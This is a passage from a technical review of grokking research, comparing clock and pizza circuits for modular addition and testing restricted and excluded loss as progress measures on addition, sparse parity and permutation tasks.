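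$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left[\cos\!\big(w_k\tfrac{a+b}{2}+\phi\big)\right]\cos(w_k c+2\phi)\,d\phi = \tfrac23\cos(w_k(a+b-c)).$$

The sum over many neurons has the required form, although no single neuron computes the answer. In the main network that Yip and colleagues studied, the sum differed from the integral by 3 to 5%. They could also bound the error using the weights alone, without running the network on every pair, but the guaranteed limit was much looser, at 48 to 70%. Of 151 trained networks, 100 had matching input and output frequencies in every neuron, and most of those fitted the integral well.

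Their main network had constant attention, so it could not multiply in its attention heads, yet the clock formula explained 98% of the variance in its full logits and the pizza formula only 86%. Yip and colleagues traced this to a weak secondary wave in most neurons, at twice the neuron's main frequency. These waves add a term proportional to $-\cos(w_k(a-b))\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$ to the logits. The term helps the correct answer most when $a$ and $b$ are nearly opposite, which is where the pizza algorithm is weakest. Zhong and colleagues had also noticed the doubled frequencies, but thought they contributed little to the predictions.

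A network can therefore use the pizza algorithm internally and still produce the logits expected of the clock algorithm. The 95% fit that Nanda and colleagues found doesn't show that their network multiplies in its attention heads, and the separate evidence about the heads covers only frequencies 35 and 52. At the other three key frequencies, the neurons receive sums of waves, much as they do in a pizza network, so the original "clock" network may well use a mixture of the two algorithms.

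He, Wang and colleagues (*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, 2026) found the same arrangement in a simpler network with no attention, trained on the whole addition table modulo 23. Each of the 512 neurons worked at a single frequency, with an output phase twice its input phase, and the phases of neurons sharing a frequency were spread evenly around the circle. A single neuron favours many wrong answers as well as the right one, but most of these errors cancel when the phases are evenly spread. He and colleagues compare this to majority voting.

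### One algorithm or several?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that clocks, pizzas and networks without attention all follow one template. This template resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, a whole number from 0 to 90 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13 must be 10. Each remainder narrows the answer to a set of evenly spaced numbers, and the two sets share only one number in that range.

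A prime modulus such as 113 has no factors to divide by, but a neuron at one frequency can still narrow the answer to an arc of that frequency's circle. Numbers that are close together on one circle are mostly far apart on the others, so a few frequencies are enough to single out the answer. McCracken and colleagues prove that the number of random frequencies needed for a good margin grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. For 113 and equally weighted cosines, their bound implies that seven random frequencies have at least a one-half probability of giving the correct answer a lead of more than a quarter of its own score. The networks that Nanda and colleagues trained use only three to five frequencies.

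The prediction matched the number of frequencies counted in trained networks over a wide range of moduli. The number also depends on the network's design. Networks with one hidden layer and no trainable embeddings use every available frequency; the one studied by He and colleagues used all 11. Adding trainable embeddings or another layer reduces the number to a handful, but McCracken and colleagues say they don't know why.

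They also found that in both clock and pizza networks, the neurons in the first layer mostly receive a simple sum of one wave in $a$ and one wave in $b$. This may be consistent with the quadratic polynomials that Nanda and colleagues fitted to the neurons' outputs after the ReLU, because applying ReLU to a sum of waves creates products of waves.

The template is deliberately abstract. McCracken and colleagues accept that very different clock and pizza circuits could implement it, so finding it in every network does not show which circuit a given network uses. They also extend the idea to networks that compose permutations, where researchers have had a similar dispute.

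Some of the same researchers have since made the stronger claim that clock and pizza networks run the same algorithm, and that the clock circuit "does not occur naturally in practice" (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025, *On the geometry and topology of representations*). They grouped a network's neurons by frequency and looked at the shape formed by each group's inputs over all pairs of numbers. The points would lie on a circle if attention had already added the angles, or fill a disc if it had averaged the embeddings. They found a disc in networks with ordinary attention too, including the clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published. Across hundreds of networks trained modulo 59, the phases in the two designs were almost indistinguishable.

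This is good evidence that the published example of a clock was mislabelled. It is weaker evidence about the network of Nanda and colleagues, where two attention heads do multiply. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained on 90% of the pairs with very light weight decay, which is far from the usual conditions for studying grokking. Their theorem also assumes that neurons receive simple sums, which excludes multiplication in attention. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026), which extends the task to several "languages" of number symbols, still describes the original network as a clock.

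### What a wrong description does to a measurement

Nanda and colleagues built their progress measures by making deletions like those above throughout training. Any mistake in the description of the circuit carries over into measures built this way.

Suppose a network has perfect pizza logits at a single frequency, and we count only waves in $a+b$ as the generalizing circuit. The pizza's extra factor averages $2/\pi$, or about 0.64, over all pairs, so the logits split into $0.64\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$ and a remainder that also depends on $a-b$. The remainder comes from the same circuit and behaves the same way on training and unseen pairs, but our measure would count it as memorization. It accounts for about 19% of the variance. On its own, it would rank the correct answer first for about 56% of all pairs, those for which the factor is above average.

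This error should be small for the network of Nanda and colleagues, because waves in $a+b$ explain 95% of the variance in its logits and removing other frequencies lowers the loss. The clock and the pizza differ mainly in how the neurons compute the logits, so the dispute matters little for a measure that uses only the logits. It would matter more for a measure based on multiplication in the attention heads, because such a measure could miss the growth of the circuit at frequencies 14, 41 and 42.

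Choosing the wrong kind of wave would be a more serious mistake, because a researcher could easily conclude that no structure was forming. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) notes that earlier work on transformers trained to multiply modulo a prime found all frequencies in use, with no clear sparse structure. Anyone who looked only for these ordinary frequencies would have no small set to track during training. The paper instead writes each nonzero number as a power of a fixed base. Modulo 7, for example, 3 is $3^1$, 2 is $3^2$, and their product 6 is $3^3$. Multiplying the numbers means adding the exponents modulo 6, so the clock account can apply to the exponents.

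## Restricted and excluded loss over the course of training

Nanda and colleagues applied the deletions that tested the rotation algorithm in the finished network to weights from many points in their main run. Each time, they deleted parts of the logits and recomputed the loss. Two of the resulting curves, restricted loss and excluded loss, are their main evidence that the generalizing circuit grows while test performance is still poor.

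### Filtering the logits

Both measures start from the Fourier transform of the logits over the two inputs. For each candidate answer $c$, the transform has 12,769 components, each the product of a wave in $a$ and a wave in $b$. The waves for each input are a constant, 56 cosines and 56 sines. The transform is exact, so the logits change only when a component is set to zero.

To compute restricted loss, Nanda and colleagues keep the constant and the 20 components that make up $\cos(w_k(a+b))$ and $\sin(w_k(a+b))$ at the five key frequencies. They set the rest to zero, turn the result back into logits and compute the usual cross-entropy loss. This is the loss the network would have if only its circuit contributed to the output.

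For excluded loss, the researchers do the opposite, removing the waves at the key frequencies and keeping everything else. They compute it only on the training pairs, where it measures how well the network can still answer from memory without its circuit. On unseen pairs, a network without its circuit would do badly at every stage of training.

The method assumes that the memorizing solution is spread across the whole transform, so that the 20 components contain almost none of it. A rough calculation supports this. Suppose a pure lookup table raises the correct logit by 20 on every training pair and does nothing elsewhere. Training pairs make up 30% of the pairs with any given sum, so the correct answer leads by an average of 6 across all pairs with that sum. The five key frequencies retain about one eleventh of that lead. Restricted loss would then be about 4.2, compared with 4.73 for uniform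 guessing. Memorization of this kind could therefore explain a small drop in restricted loss, but not a drop to near zero.

*Grokking Modular Addition* (Balcells, 2024) analysed the saved weights of a run with the same design and computed restricted loss both on all pairs and on the training pairs. The two curves were identical. Balcells took this as a sign that only the general solution uses these waves, but the filtering makes the curves agree almost automatically. Balcells kept only waves in $a+b$, so the filtered logits depend only on the sum. Each sum occurs in about 34 training pairs and 79 unseen ones, so both curves average the same 113 values with slightly different weights.

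Excluded loss is technically also a function of the test data, because the transform needs the network's outputs on every pair. Nanda and Lieberum (2022) note this in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, the first write-up of this work. They thought that fitting the waves to the training logits alone would probably be enough.

### A toy network with seven numbers

The earlier example with modulus 7, in which the correct answer led every other by 3.5, shows why restricted loss can fall first. Let the circuit have a strength $s$ that multiplies all the scores, so that its margin is $3.5s$. On some unseen pair, let the memorizing solution add 5 to the logit of one wrong answer. If the filter removes that 5 completely, the two losses on this pair are

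$$L_{\text{restricted}} = \log\big(1+6e^{-3.5s}\big), \qquad L_{\text{test}} = \log\big(1+5e^{-3.5s}+e^{5-3.5s}\big).$$

| Circuit strength $s$ | Restricted loss | Full test loss | Network's margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.95 | 5.04 | −5 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 3.32 | −3.25 |
| 1 | 0.17 | 1.73 | −1.5 |
| 2 | 0.005 | 0.13 | 2 |

At $s=1$ the circuit alone would answer correctly with a loss of 0.17, but the network still gives the wrong answer. Its answer changes only when $s$ passes 1.43, because the circuit is then strong enough to overcome a fixed amount of interference. Nothing special happens to the circuit itself at that point.

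The full test loss falls from the beginning, as in the earlier example of a steadily growing circuit, so the toy model explains the head start but not the plateau. The interference would have to grow from 5 to about 8.5 for the test loss to stay at 5.04 until $s=1$.

### What a rise in excluded loss means

In the toy model, the circuit grows on top of a memorizing solution that never changes. Deleting the circuit always leaves that same solution, so excluded loss would stay constant however strong the circuit became. A rise in excluded loss therefore can't come from the circuit's growth alone. The rest of the network must also be getting worse at answering the training pairs on its own.

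To see how the losses would move during such a handover, suppose the modulus is 113 and the circuit steadily replaces the memorizing solution while the margin on training pairs stays at 20. The memorizing solution contributes $M$ to this margin and the circuit contributes $C = 20-M$. On unseen pairs, the memorizing solution instead adds $M$ to one wrong answer.

| $M$ | $C$ | Training loss | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Test loss |
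|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 0.0000002 | 0.0000002 | 4.7 | 20 |
| 15 | 5 | 0.0000002 | 0.00003 | 0.56 | 10 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.0000002 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 15 | 0.0000002 | 0.56 | 0.00003 | 0.00008 |
| 0 | 20 | 0.0000002 | 4.7 | 0.0000002 | 0.0000002 |

The exchange is not visible in the training loss. Halfway through it, excluded loss has risen by more than four orders of magnitude and restricted loss has fallen by almost three, but on unseen pairs the model has only just begun to score the right answer as high as the wrong one.

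The test loss halves by the second row, but on a logarithmic axis running from $10^{-7}$ to $10^2$, that drop takes up only 3% of the height. A test loss that looks flat on such a plot could therefore have declined moderately. In the run that Balcells analysed, the plotted test loss was "essentially unchanged (or even slightly worse)" until shortly before epoch 10,000. If it really did not fall, the interference on unseen pairs must have been more persistent than in this table.

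### The main run

Nanda and colleagues found that the curves from the main run divide training into three phases, after which the network is stable.

| Measure | Memorization (epochs 0–1,400) | Circuit formation (1,400–9,400) | Cleanup (9,400–14,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test loss | stays high | stays flat | drops suddenly |
| Excluded loss | falls with the training loss | rises | levels off |
| Restricted loss | stays high | starts to fall | keeps falling |
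| Fourier sparsity | roughly flat | rises slowly | rises sharply |
| Sum of squared weights | rises | falls smoothly | falls sharply |

During memorization, excluded loss falls together with training loss, so the network is fitting the training pairs without the key frequencies it will later depend on. Once it has fitted the pairs, training loss stays flat while excluded loss climbs, as expected if the network is replacing memorization with an algorithm that uses those frequencies. Removing them hurts training performance more and more, thousands of epochs before performance on unseen pairs improves.

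Fourier sparsity describes how unevenly the network spreads its weights over the frequencies. Nanda and colleagues measured it for the embeddings and for the final map from neurons to logits, using the Gini coefficient, a common measure of income inequality. The coefficient is 0 if all frequencies have the same size and approaches 1 as the weight concentrates in a few. If five of 56 frequencies had equal size and the rest were zero, it would be 0.91.

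The sum of squared weights falls throughout circuit formation. Nanda and colleagues infer that weight decay probably drives this phase, since the finished circuit needs less weight than the memorizing solution to reach the same training loss. Balcells found that the sum was about 3.5 times larger just after memorization than after the test loss had fallen. Much of this drop came soon after memorization, long before test performance changed.

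Balcells found that restricted loss was already four to five orders of magnitude lower than test loss while test loss was falling. The ratio of test loss to restricted loss later settled at around 230. The final figures of Nanda and colleagues imply a ratio of only about 3, so the size of the gap seems to depend on details of the run or the calculation.

Nanda and colleagues also plotted the accuracy of the filtered network, which improved before ordinary test accuracy. This curve is not reliable on its own, because even an ideal lookup table would, after filtering, still give the correct answer a small lead for most sums, and a small lead is enough for accuracy. Loss is more reliable because it is low only when the lead is large.

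### Other runs

Nanda and colleagues repeated the measurements on their four other networks of the same design. In each, restricted loss began to fall first, and sparsity rose slowly until cleanup, then quickly. All five networks finished memorizing by around epoch 1,400, but the timing of circuit formation and cleanup varied between networks. The paper shows restricted loss and sparsity for these four runs, but not excluded loss.

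The results for two-layer transformers are less clear. Their training showed slingshots, sudden spikes in the loss that Nanda and colleagues suspect arise from the way the optimizer handles gradients of very different sizes. Three of the five networks ended with a test loss between 0.02 and 0.07, far above that of the one-layer networks. In the one run for which excluded loss was plotted, it rose fairly smoothly before the test loss fell. In a one-layer network trained without weight decay, excluded loss did not rise and the network never generalized.

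### From the curves to gradual growth

The case for gradual growth depends on both measures. A falling restricted loss shows that the key-frequency waves are getting better at addition, even on pairs the network has never seen. It doesn't show that the network relies on them, because the filter has removed whatever competes with them. A rising excluded loss shows that training performance increasingly depends on those waves. Together, the two measures are strong evidence against the random-walk account of the plateau.

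How the exchange happens is less clear. A reader of the 2022 post by Nanda and Lieberum asked why training would strengthen a circuit that is still too weak to replace the memorized answers, when it also penalizes the extra weights. Nanda replied that the network was probably weakening its memorization at the same time, but that he had not looked closely enough to be confident.

Nanda and Lieberum suggest that some changes satisfy both pressures on the weights. For instance, a network that exploits $a+b=b+a$ has only about half as much of the addition table to memorize. Using such regularities lets it fit the training pairs equally well with smaller weights, and using more of them moves it towards the general rule. They describe this explanation as fairly speculative.

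### Frequencies chosen in hindsight

Nanda and colleagues chose the key frequencies by examining the finished network. Barez and colleagues note that researchers usually construct progress measures this way, by analysing the completed mechanism and then applying the measure to earlier checkpoints.

A random walk appears, in hindsight, to approach its endpoint steadily, because the average squared distance between its position at step $t$ and its final position at step $T$ is proportional to $T-t$. Increasing similarity to a network's final weights, by any measure, could therefore reflect random movement rather than progress. Google PAIR, a research group at Google, reports that on a simpler task most weights interpolate smoothly between the memorizing and generalizing solutions, but that observation alone would not rule out a random walk.

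Restricted loss is much less vulnerable to this problem because it measures performance rather than resemblance. There are about 3.8 million ways to choose five frequencies out of 56, but a lucky choice could not give correct answers with large margins for all 113 sums. If a filtered network from epoch 8,000 has a very low loss, then a working circuit existed at that epoch, however the researchers chose the frequencies.

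Nanda and colleagues also describe a version of excluded loss that does not need the final network. At each checkpoint, they remove each of the 56 frequencies in turn and take the largest resulting loss. They say its curves were broadly similar but don't show them. This version still requires knowing that the network will use waves.

Kumar and Sankaranarayanan avoid selecting frequencies by measuring the share of the variation in the hidden features that depends only on $a+b$, whatever its frequency. In their networks for addition modulo 31, this share rose from about 0.02 to 0.12 over a window they had fixed in advance. That is a larger rise than it sounds, because the share would be only 0.4 even in an idealized network with the largest possible margin. However, the share could have risen partly because the other variation declined, and test accuracy improved during the same window, so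 the rise alone does not establish that structure came first. Their refitted output layer is stronger evidence of this, because it generalized before the network did.

Hindsight is a more serious problem for anyone who wants a warning during training. Balcells tracked the Fourier transform of the embeddings. Two of the key frequencies were visible as small peaks at epoch 200, all of them were visible by epoch 7,000, and they were major peaks by epoch 9,000. An observer at epoch 200 would not have known which other peaks would follow. Even the finished embeddings could have misled an observer, because they contain a sixth frequency that the neurons do not use. Nanda and Lieberum identify it as 31.

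A wrong list of key frequencies can badly distort restricted loss. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) measured restricted loss in networks that had finished learning modular addition or subtraction. For addition, restricted loss was about half the training loss, which was around 0.0000001. For subtraction, the training loss was similar, but restricted loss was 0.71. The subtraction network also depended on frequencies that did not qualify as key when removed one at a time. Someone tracking restricted loss with a list that omitted these frequencies would conclude that the circuit was only partly formed, even though the network's answers were nearly perfect.

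### How gradual is the growth?

Loss is a nonlinear function of a circuit's strength, so the shape of the restricted-loss curve, like that of the test-loss curve, depends partly on the axis scale. In the modulus 7 toy example, restricted loss falls by 1.78 as $s$ rises from 0 to 1 and by only 0.16 as $s$ rises from 1 to 2, but the second drop looks larger on a logarithmic axis.

Nanda and colleagues report that restricted loss has an inflection point when the test loss starts to fall. The nonlinearity probably cannot explain this inflection, because once the loss is well below 1, a steeper line on a logarithmic axis means that the margin itself is growing faster. The gap that Balcells measured suggests that restricted loss in the main run was already that low. If the test loss was still about 10 when it was four orders of magnitude above restricted loss, restricted loss was about 0.001. That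 corresponds to a margin of about 12 if all wrong answers tie, compared with about 21 for the filtered logits of the finished network. By this rough estimate, the circuit had reached more than half its final strength before the test loss fell, and a substantial part was still to come.

Nanda and colleagues also tracked a quantity without this distortion. They fitted the logits at each checkpoint with the five waves $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$ and plotted the coefficients, which are directly proportional to the circuit's contribution. The coefficients grew smoothly but not steadily, and these curves too had inflection points at the boundaries between phases.

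The sharp rise in sparsity during cleanup is weaker evidence of a sudden change in the circuit. Suppose five of the 56 frequencies have size 10 and the others size 1, which gives a Gini coefficient of 0.41. If weight decay shrinks the others to 0.1, the coefficient doubles to 0.82, although the five key frequencies have not changed. Sparsity therefore responds strongly to the removal of the other frequencies. Google PAIR found something similar in its simpler task, where the test loss dropped sharply as weight decay pruned the last weights attached to irrelevant digits.

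Some changes in the main computation seem to come late. In the run that Balcells analysed, the attention heads began to give the two inputs equal average weight only around epochs 9,000 to 10,000. Most neurons came to respond to a single frequency while the test loss was falling. Nanda and colleagues write that the circuit forms "well before" grokking occurs. It would be more accurate to say that a circuit able to generalize on its own exists by then, and that training continues to strengthen and tidy it.

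### A narrower claim than "nothing happens fast"

In an appendix they label as speculation, Nanda and colleagues propose that grokking occurs when a phase transition coincides with limited data and regularization. They expect the circuit to grow faster as it nears completion, and the removal of the memorizing solution to speed up with it. The 2022 post by Nanda and Lieberum has a section headed "Grokking = Phase Changes + Regularisation + Limited Data". Their account therefore allows for abrupt change, although the abstract by Nanda and colleagues contrasts gradual amplification with "a sudden shift".

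By a phase change they mean a loss curve that is flat, then drops quickly, then flattens again. They prefer an informal, "I know it when I see it" definition and make no claim about how the curve changes with problem size. Their evidence suggests that something relevant grows during the plateau. It is compatible with a fast final stage, and it does not address whether a sharp boundary separates settings that generalize from those that do not.

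The measures also don't predict when the fast stage will begin. Nanda and colleagues say they lack a general notion of a critical point that would let them forecast it, and *From Approximation to Emergence* still lists predicting the delay from the task and architecture as an open question. A falling restricted loss would at least show that a change is coming, but how far ahead varies. *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* (Lin and Wang, 2026) reports that on a task where the network judges whether two numbers have the same parity, restricted loss began to fall only about 50 epochs before test loss.

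## Progress measures on parity and group tasks

The evidence from restricted and excluded loss comes mostly from modular addition, so the algorithm's growth during the plateau might be peculiar to that task. Researchers can make similar measurements on any task whose rule they know. Results on parity and permutation tasks are mixed.

### Searching for the signs that matter

In the sparse parity task, the input is a list of $n$ random signs, each $+1$ or $-1$, and the label is the product of $k$ of them. The positions of those $k$ signs are the same for every input, and the network has to learn them from examples. For instance, if $n = 5$ and the label is the product of the first two signs, then $(+1,-1,-1,+1,+1)$ has the label $-1$.

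A product that leaves out one relevant sign, or includes one irrelevant sign, matches the label on exactly half of all inputs. The error can therefore stay near 50% for most of training, which makes it plausible that training is a blind search. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) tested this "stumbling in the dark" hypothesis in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*.

The experiments used more than a dozen kinds of network on lists of up to 30 signs with two to four relevant positions, mostly with fresh examples at every step. Most error curves were flat for a long time and then dropped quickly, but the timing did not fit a blind search. A search with the same small chance of success at every step would sometimes succeed almost at once, and none of a million trials did. Runs from the same initial weights finished at similar times even with different examples. Beyond a certain width, wider networks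 learned no faster, although a blind search should speed up when more neurons search in parallel.

### The Fourier gap

Barak and colleagues explain this by showing that the very first gradient can already contain information about the relevant positions. Take a single ReLU neuron whose weights all start at 1, and train it to increase the correlation between its output and the label $y$. Averaged over all inputs, the gradient for weight $i$ is

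$$g_i = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\,y\,x_i\,f(x)\,\big],$$

where $f(x)$ is 1 when the signs add up to a positive number, which makes the neuron active, and 0 otherwise. If position $i$ is relevant, $x_i$ occurs twice in $y\,x_i$ and cancels, leaving a product of $k-1$ signs. If position $i$ is irrelevant, $y\,x_i$ is a product of $k+1$ signs. Since $f$ is a majority vote over the signs, the gradient depends on how strongly a majority vote correlates with each of these products.

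For five signs with two relevant positions, the gradient works out at $-3/16$ for each relevant weight and $+1/16$ for each irrelevant one. A step of gradient descent therefore raises the two relevant weights and slightly lowers the other three. The difference in size, here $1/8$, is the Fourier gap. In general, let $\hat f(T)$ be the average of $f(x)$ times the product of the signs in a set $T$. Then $f$ has a gap of $\gamma$ at the relevant set $S$ if

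$$|\hat f(S^-)| \ge |\hat f(S^+)| + \gamma$$

for every $S^-$ that lacks one relevant position and every $S^+$ that has one irrelevant position too many.

For a majority vote, the gap shrinks as $n^{-(k-1)/2}$. A batch of examples gives only a noisy estimate of the average gradient, so detecting the gap takes roughly $n^{k-1}$ examples. With smaller batches, each step favours the relevant weights only slightly on average, so the advantage has to build up over many steps.

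Barak and colleagues proved that gradient descent can succeed on this task in restricted settings. Their theorem for ReLU networks with one hidden layer requires an even $k$, initial weights of $\pm1$ and batches of about $n^k$ examples. With batches that large, the relevant positions can be distinguished after a single step, so the theorem does not describe slow growth during a plateau.

Their second theorem does, for a network designed to make the mathematics tractable. It splits the input into $k$ blocks with one relevant position each, computes a weighted sum of every block and multiplies the sums. The average gradient is then zero for all the irrelevant weights. If every weight starts at 1 and training follows the average gradient, each relevant weight $v$ grows according to

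$$\frac{dv}{dt} = v^{k-1}, \qquad\text{so for } k=3, \qquad v(t) = \frac{1}{1-t}.$$

Suppose each of three blocks contains 10,000 irrelevant signs. The sum of the signs in each block typically has a magnitude of about 100, and the network becomes reliable only when $v$ is well above 100.

| Time $t$ | Relevant weight $v$ | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50.00% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 50.00% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 49.97% |
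| 0.99 | 100 | 34% |
| 0.997 | 333 | 0.1% |

The relevant weights double in the first half of training, while the error falls by about two millionths. By the theorem, for $k \ge 3$, the share of training spent with an error above 49% approaches 100% as the input gets longer. In this example, the share is about 97%.

In principle, the loss is more informative than the error. For this network it equals $-v^3$, which falls from $-1$ to $-8$ by the halfway point. But the network's output on a single input is typically about a million in magnitude, so sampling noise would hide the change on any ordinary test set. The growth is gradual in that it never stops, but it also accelerates sharply.

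Barak and colleagues also looked for signs of this process in more ordinary settings. With 15 signs, they could compute gradients exactly by averaging over all inputs. Neurons with random initial weights often had gaps comparable to that of a majority vote, but these measurements used a weaker definition of a gap, which requires only one relevant position to stand out. In a network with a single sine-wave neuron, the gap tended to widen during training. They also tracked the largest change in any one weight since the start of training. This change grew gradually while the error was flat, and behaved differently when they trained on noise.

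This is good evidence against blind search on this task, but less direct evidence about grokking, because a network trained on fresh examples has no memorizing solution to compete with the growing features. Barak and colleagues observed grokking when they trained on small fixed datasets with weight decay, but their theorems do not cover that case.

### A few neurons take over

Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023), in *A Tale of Two Circuits*, studied sparse parity with a fixed training set of 1,000 examples. Each input had 40 signs, three of which determined the label. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 1,000 ReLU neurons five times with weight decay, using a new training set for each run.

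To see how many neurons mattered, they deleted neurons in order of the size of their incoming weights, smallest first, for as long as the network's predictions stayed the same. They called the remaining neurons the active subnetwork. It shrank by orders of magnitude at about the same time as the test loss fell, and ended with 6, 6, 6, 8 and 8 neurons in the five runs.

Those sizes suggest that the neurons recognize combinations of signs. Three signs have eight possible combinations, so eight neurons can recognize one each, and Merrill and colleagues also constructed a version with six. They call this explanation speculative because they inferred it from the sizes alone. A four-neuron solution also exists, but training did not produce one.

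They then followed the final neurons back through training. Until shortly before the test loss fell, these neurons had about the same average weight norm as the rest of the network and as a random group of the same size. Their norm then grew rapidly while the other neurons' norm decayed. In the plots of individual neurons, the neurons most active during memorization grew slightly before dying out. Merrill and colleagues describe this as competition between a dense network that fits the training data and a sparse one that generalizes.

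The norms of the generalizing neurons gave little advance sign of the transition, but a neuron's norm is a poor guide to what it has learned. A neuron with 40 incoming weights of size 1 has a norm of 6.3. If its three relevant weights grow to 3.65 and the other 37 fall to zero, the norm is still 6.3, but the neuron now responds only to the three relevant inputs. The amplification that Barak's group describes could therefore be well under way before the norm changes.

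The second measurement could also miss a circuit that forms before the transition. Merrill and colleagues tested how often the final neurons, acting alone, agreed with the full network's answers on unseen inputs, and found that agreement rose at the transition. Before the transition, however, the full network was close to guessing, so even neurons that had already solved the task would have agreed with it only about half the time. Comparing the neurons' answers with the correct labels would be closer to restricted loss and could reveal a working circuit earlier.

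A separate experiment showed that the early solution need not be pure memorization. Merrill and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on modular addition and found test accuracy above chance before grokking. This accuracy matched the share of test pairs that a network could answer by swapping the two numbers and looking up the result in the training set. On division, where swapping does not work, accuracy before grokking was close to zero. This supports Nanda and Lieberum's suggestion that a network can use $a+b=b+a$ before it learns the full rule.

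### Composing permutations

Rearranging five objects twice is equivalent to a single rearrangement. Five objects have 120 possible rearrangements, or permutations, so a table that combines every pair has 14,400 entries. It is like the addition table for modular addition, and both tables describe groups. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained a network with one hidden layer of 128 neurons on 40% of the permutation table and adapted the two progress measures to this task.

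Their account of the finished circuit relies on representations, in a mathematical sense of the word. A representation assigns a matrix $\rho(a)$ to every element $a$ so that combining elements corresponds to multiplying their matrices. The proposed circuit looks up $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$, multiplies them, and scores each candidate answer $c$ by

$$\mathrm{tr}\big(\rho(a)\rho(b)\rho(c^{-1})\big) = \mathrm{tr}\,\rho(abc^{-1}),$$

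where $c^{-1}$ undoes $c$ and the trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The score is highest when $c$ is the correct answer, because $abc^{-1}$ then changes nothing. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the score is $2\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, so the clock algorithm is a special case.

The main network used two representations. The sign representation is a single number, $+1$ for permutations made of an even number of swaps and $-1$ for the others, so it can rule out half the candidates but cannot choose among the rest. The standard representation uses 4 × 4 matrices, and its score is the number of objects that $c$ and the correct answer put in the same place, minus one. The correct answer scores 4, and an answer with two objects swapped scores 2.

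Together the two scores explain 84.8% of the variance in the logits. When Chughtai and colleagues removed the sign component from the logits, the loss rose from 0.0000024 to 0.0006. When they removed the standard component instead, it rose to 7.23, above the 4.79 expected from uniform guessing.

To compute restricted loss during training, they kept only the 17 directions in the hidden layer that correspond to the entries of these matrices for the product $ab$. For excluded loss, they removed those directions and measured the loss on the training pairs. The main run went as follows:

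| Epoch | Event |
|---|---|
| About 250 | The sign representation appears in the logits |
| By 2,000 | The network has memorized the training pairs |
| 2,200 to 87,000 | Excluded loss rises and test loss stays flat; restricted loss starts to fall before the end |
| About 50,000 | The standard representation appears in the logits |
| 87,000 to 120,000 | Test loss falls and restricted loss keeps falling |

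As in modular addition, the network changed internally long before the test loss moved. But Chughtai and colleagues report that it learned each representation "suddenly", at about the same time in the embeddings and in the output weights. The standard representation, which accounts for most of the computation, appeared more than 30,000 epochs before the test loss fell, so a fairly abrupt change took place during the plateau. Some of the abruptness may come from the measures, since a representation's share of the weights, like Fourier sparsity, can rise because everything else shrinks.

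The network learned the sign representation while it was still memorizing, and Chughtai and colleagues found that networks consistently learned it even when they never generalized. Its early appearance therefore does not reliably predict generalization. In another run, the test loss fell, levelled off while the network learned an additional representation around epoch 100,000, and then fell again. A measure that adds up every representation would not show these steps separately.

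The representations that networks learned also varied across 50 runs on the same task, so a researcher could not know in advance which ones to track. Chughtai and colleagues calculated the final restricted loss for seven groups and two network designs. In all eight networks trained on permutations of five objects, restricted loss was below test loss. In one transformer that learned addition modulo 118, however, test loss was 0.00000016 and restricted loss was 1.01. The selected components clearly left out something the network needed, as the list of key frequencies did in the earlier subtraction example.

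### Two descriptions of the same circuit

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the permutation experiment and reached a different conclusion. They found no evidence that the networks multiply matrices, except in the trivial case of the sign. In their account, neurons sort permutations into cosets, which are equal-sized classes derived from a smaller group inside the full one. For example, all the permutations that move object 5 to place 1 form a coset.

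Suppose a pair of neurons tests whether applying $b$ and then $a$ moves object 5 to place 1. The permutation $b$ moves object 5 to some place, and $a$ moves the object in some place to place 1. The test succeeds if these two places are the same. Each neuron receives one number from $a$ and one from $b$, chosen so that they cancel exactly when the places match. With 25 such tests, one for each pairing of object and place, a network can identify the combined permutation.

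This account predicts that replacing ReLU with the absolute value should improve the network. A ReLU neuron outputs zero when its inputs cancel, but also when their sum is negative, so some failures produce the same output as successes. The absolute value should remove this ambiguity. Stander and colleagues made the replacement in 128 trained networks without retraining them, and the mean loss fell from about $2\times10^{-6}$ to $4\times10^{-13}$. They argue that the matrix account does not predict this improvement.

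The disagreement affects the progress measures less than one might expect. The number of places where a candidate agrees with the correct answer equals the standard representation's score plus one, so both accounts predict the same pattern of logits. The indicator for whether $ab$ moves object 5 to place 1 is also a linear combination of a constant and the entries of the standard matrix for $ab$, so the directions kept for restricted loss can capture a coset circuit of this kind. The measure can correctly show that a computation depending on $ab$ is growing even if the original explanation of that computation is wrong.

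The disagreement matters more when researchers count or date individual circuits. The cosets of many smaller groups involve several representations. Stander and colleagues found that circuits based on the symmetries of a pentagon behaved identically but appeared under different representations in different runs. Someone who tracks representations separately could mistake one circuit for two, or miss part of it by omitting a representation.

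Stander and colleagues also measured when the neurons became organized. They added up a neuron's variance within each coset and divided by its total variance, which gives zero if the neuron takes a single value on each coset. In one run, the median of this ratio stayed near 1 and then dropped rapidly as the test loss approached a small value. The change was more gradual in their example of a single neuron, whose ratio was 2.96 at step 100,000 and below 0.00001 at step 130,000. That neuron distinguishes six cosets, so its ratio would be about 6 if its values were unrelated to them. The cosets therefore already explained about half of its variance by step 100,000, and the remaining variance within cosets had almost disappeared by step 130,000.

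### A task with almost no warning

The parity-matching task studied by Lin and Wang is the clearest exception to the pattern in modular addition. The input is two numbers from 0 to 47, and the label is 1 if both are odd or both are even. As in modular addition, each number is a separate symbol, so the network has to learn from the training pairs which numbers have the same parity. The training set covers only 267 of the 2,304 possible pairs. The network has four hidden layers of 128 neurons each, while the main experiments on modular addition and permutations use one hidden layer.

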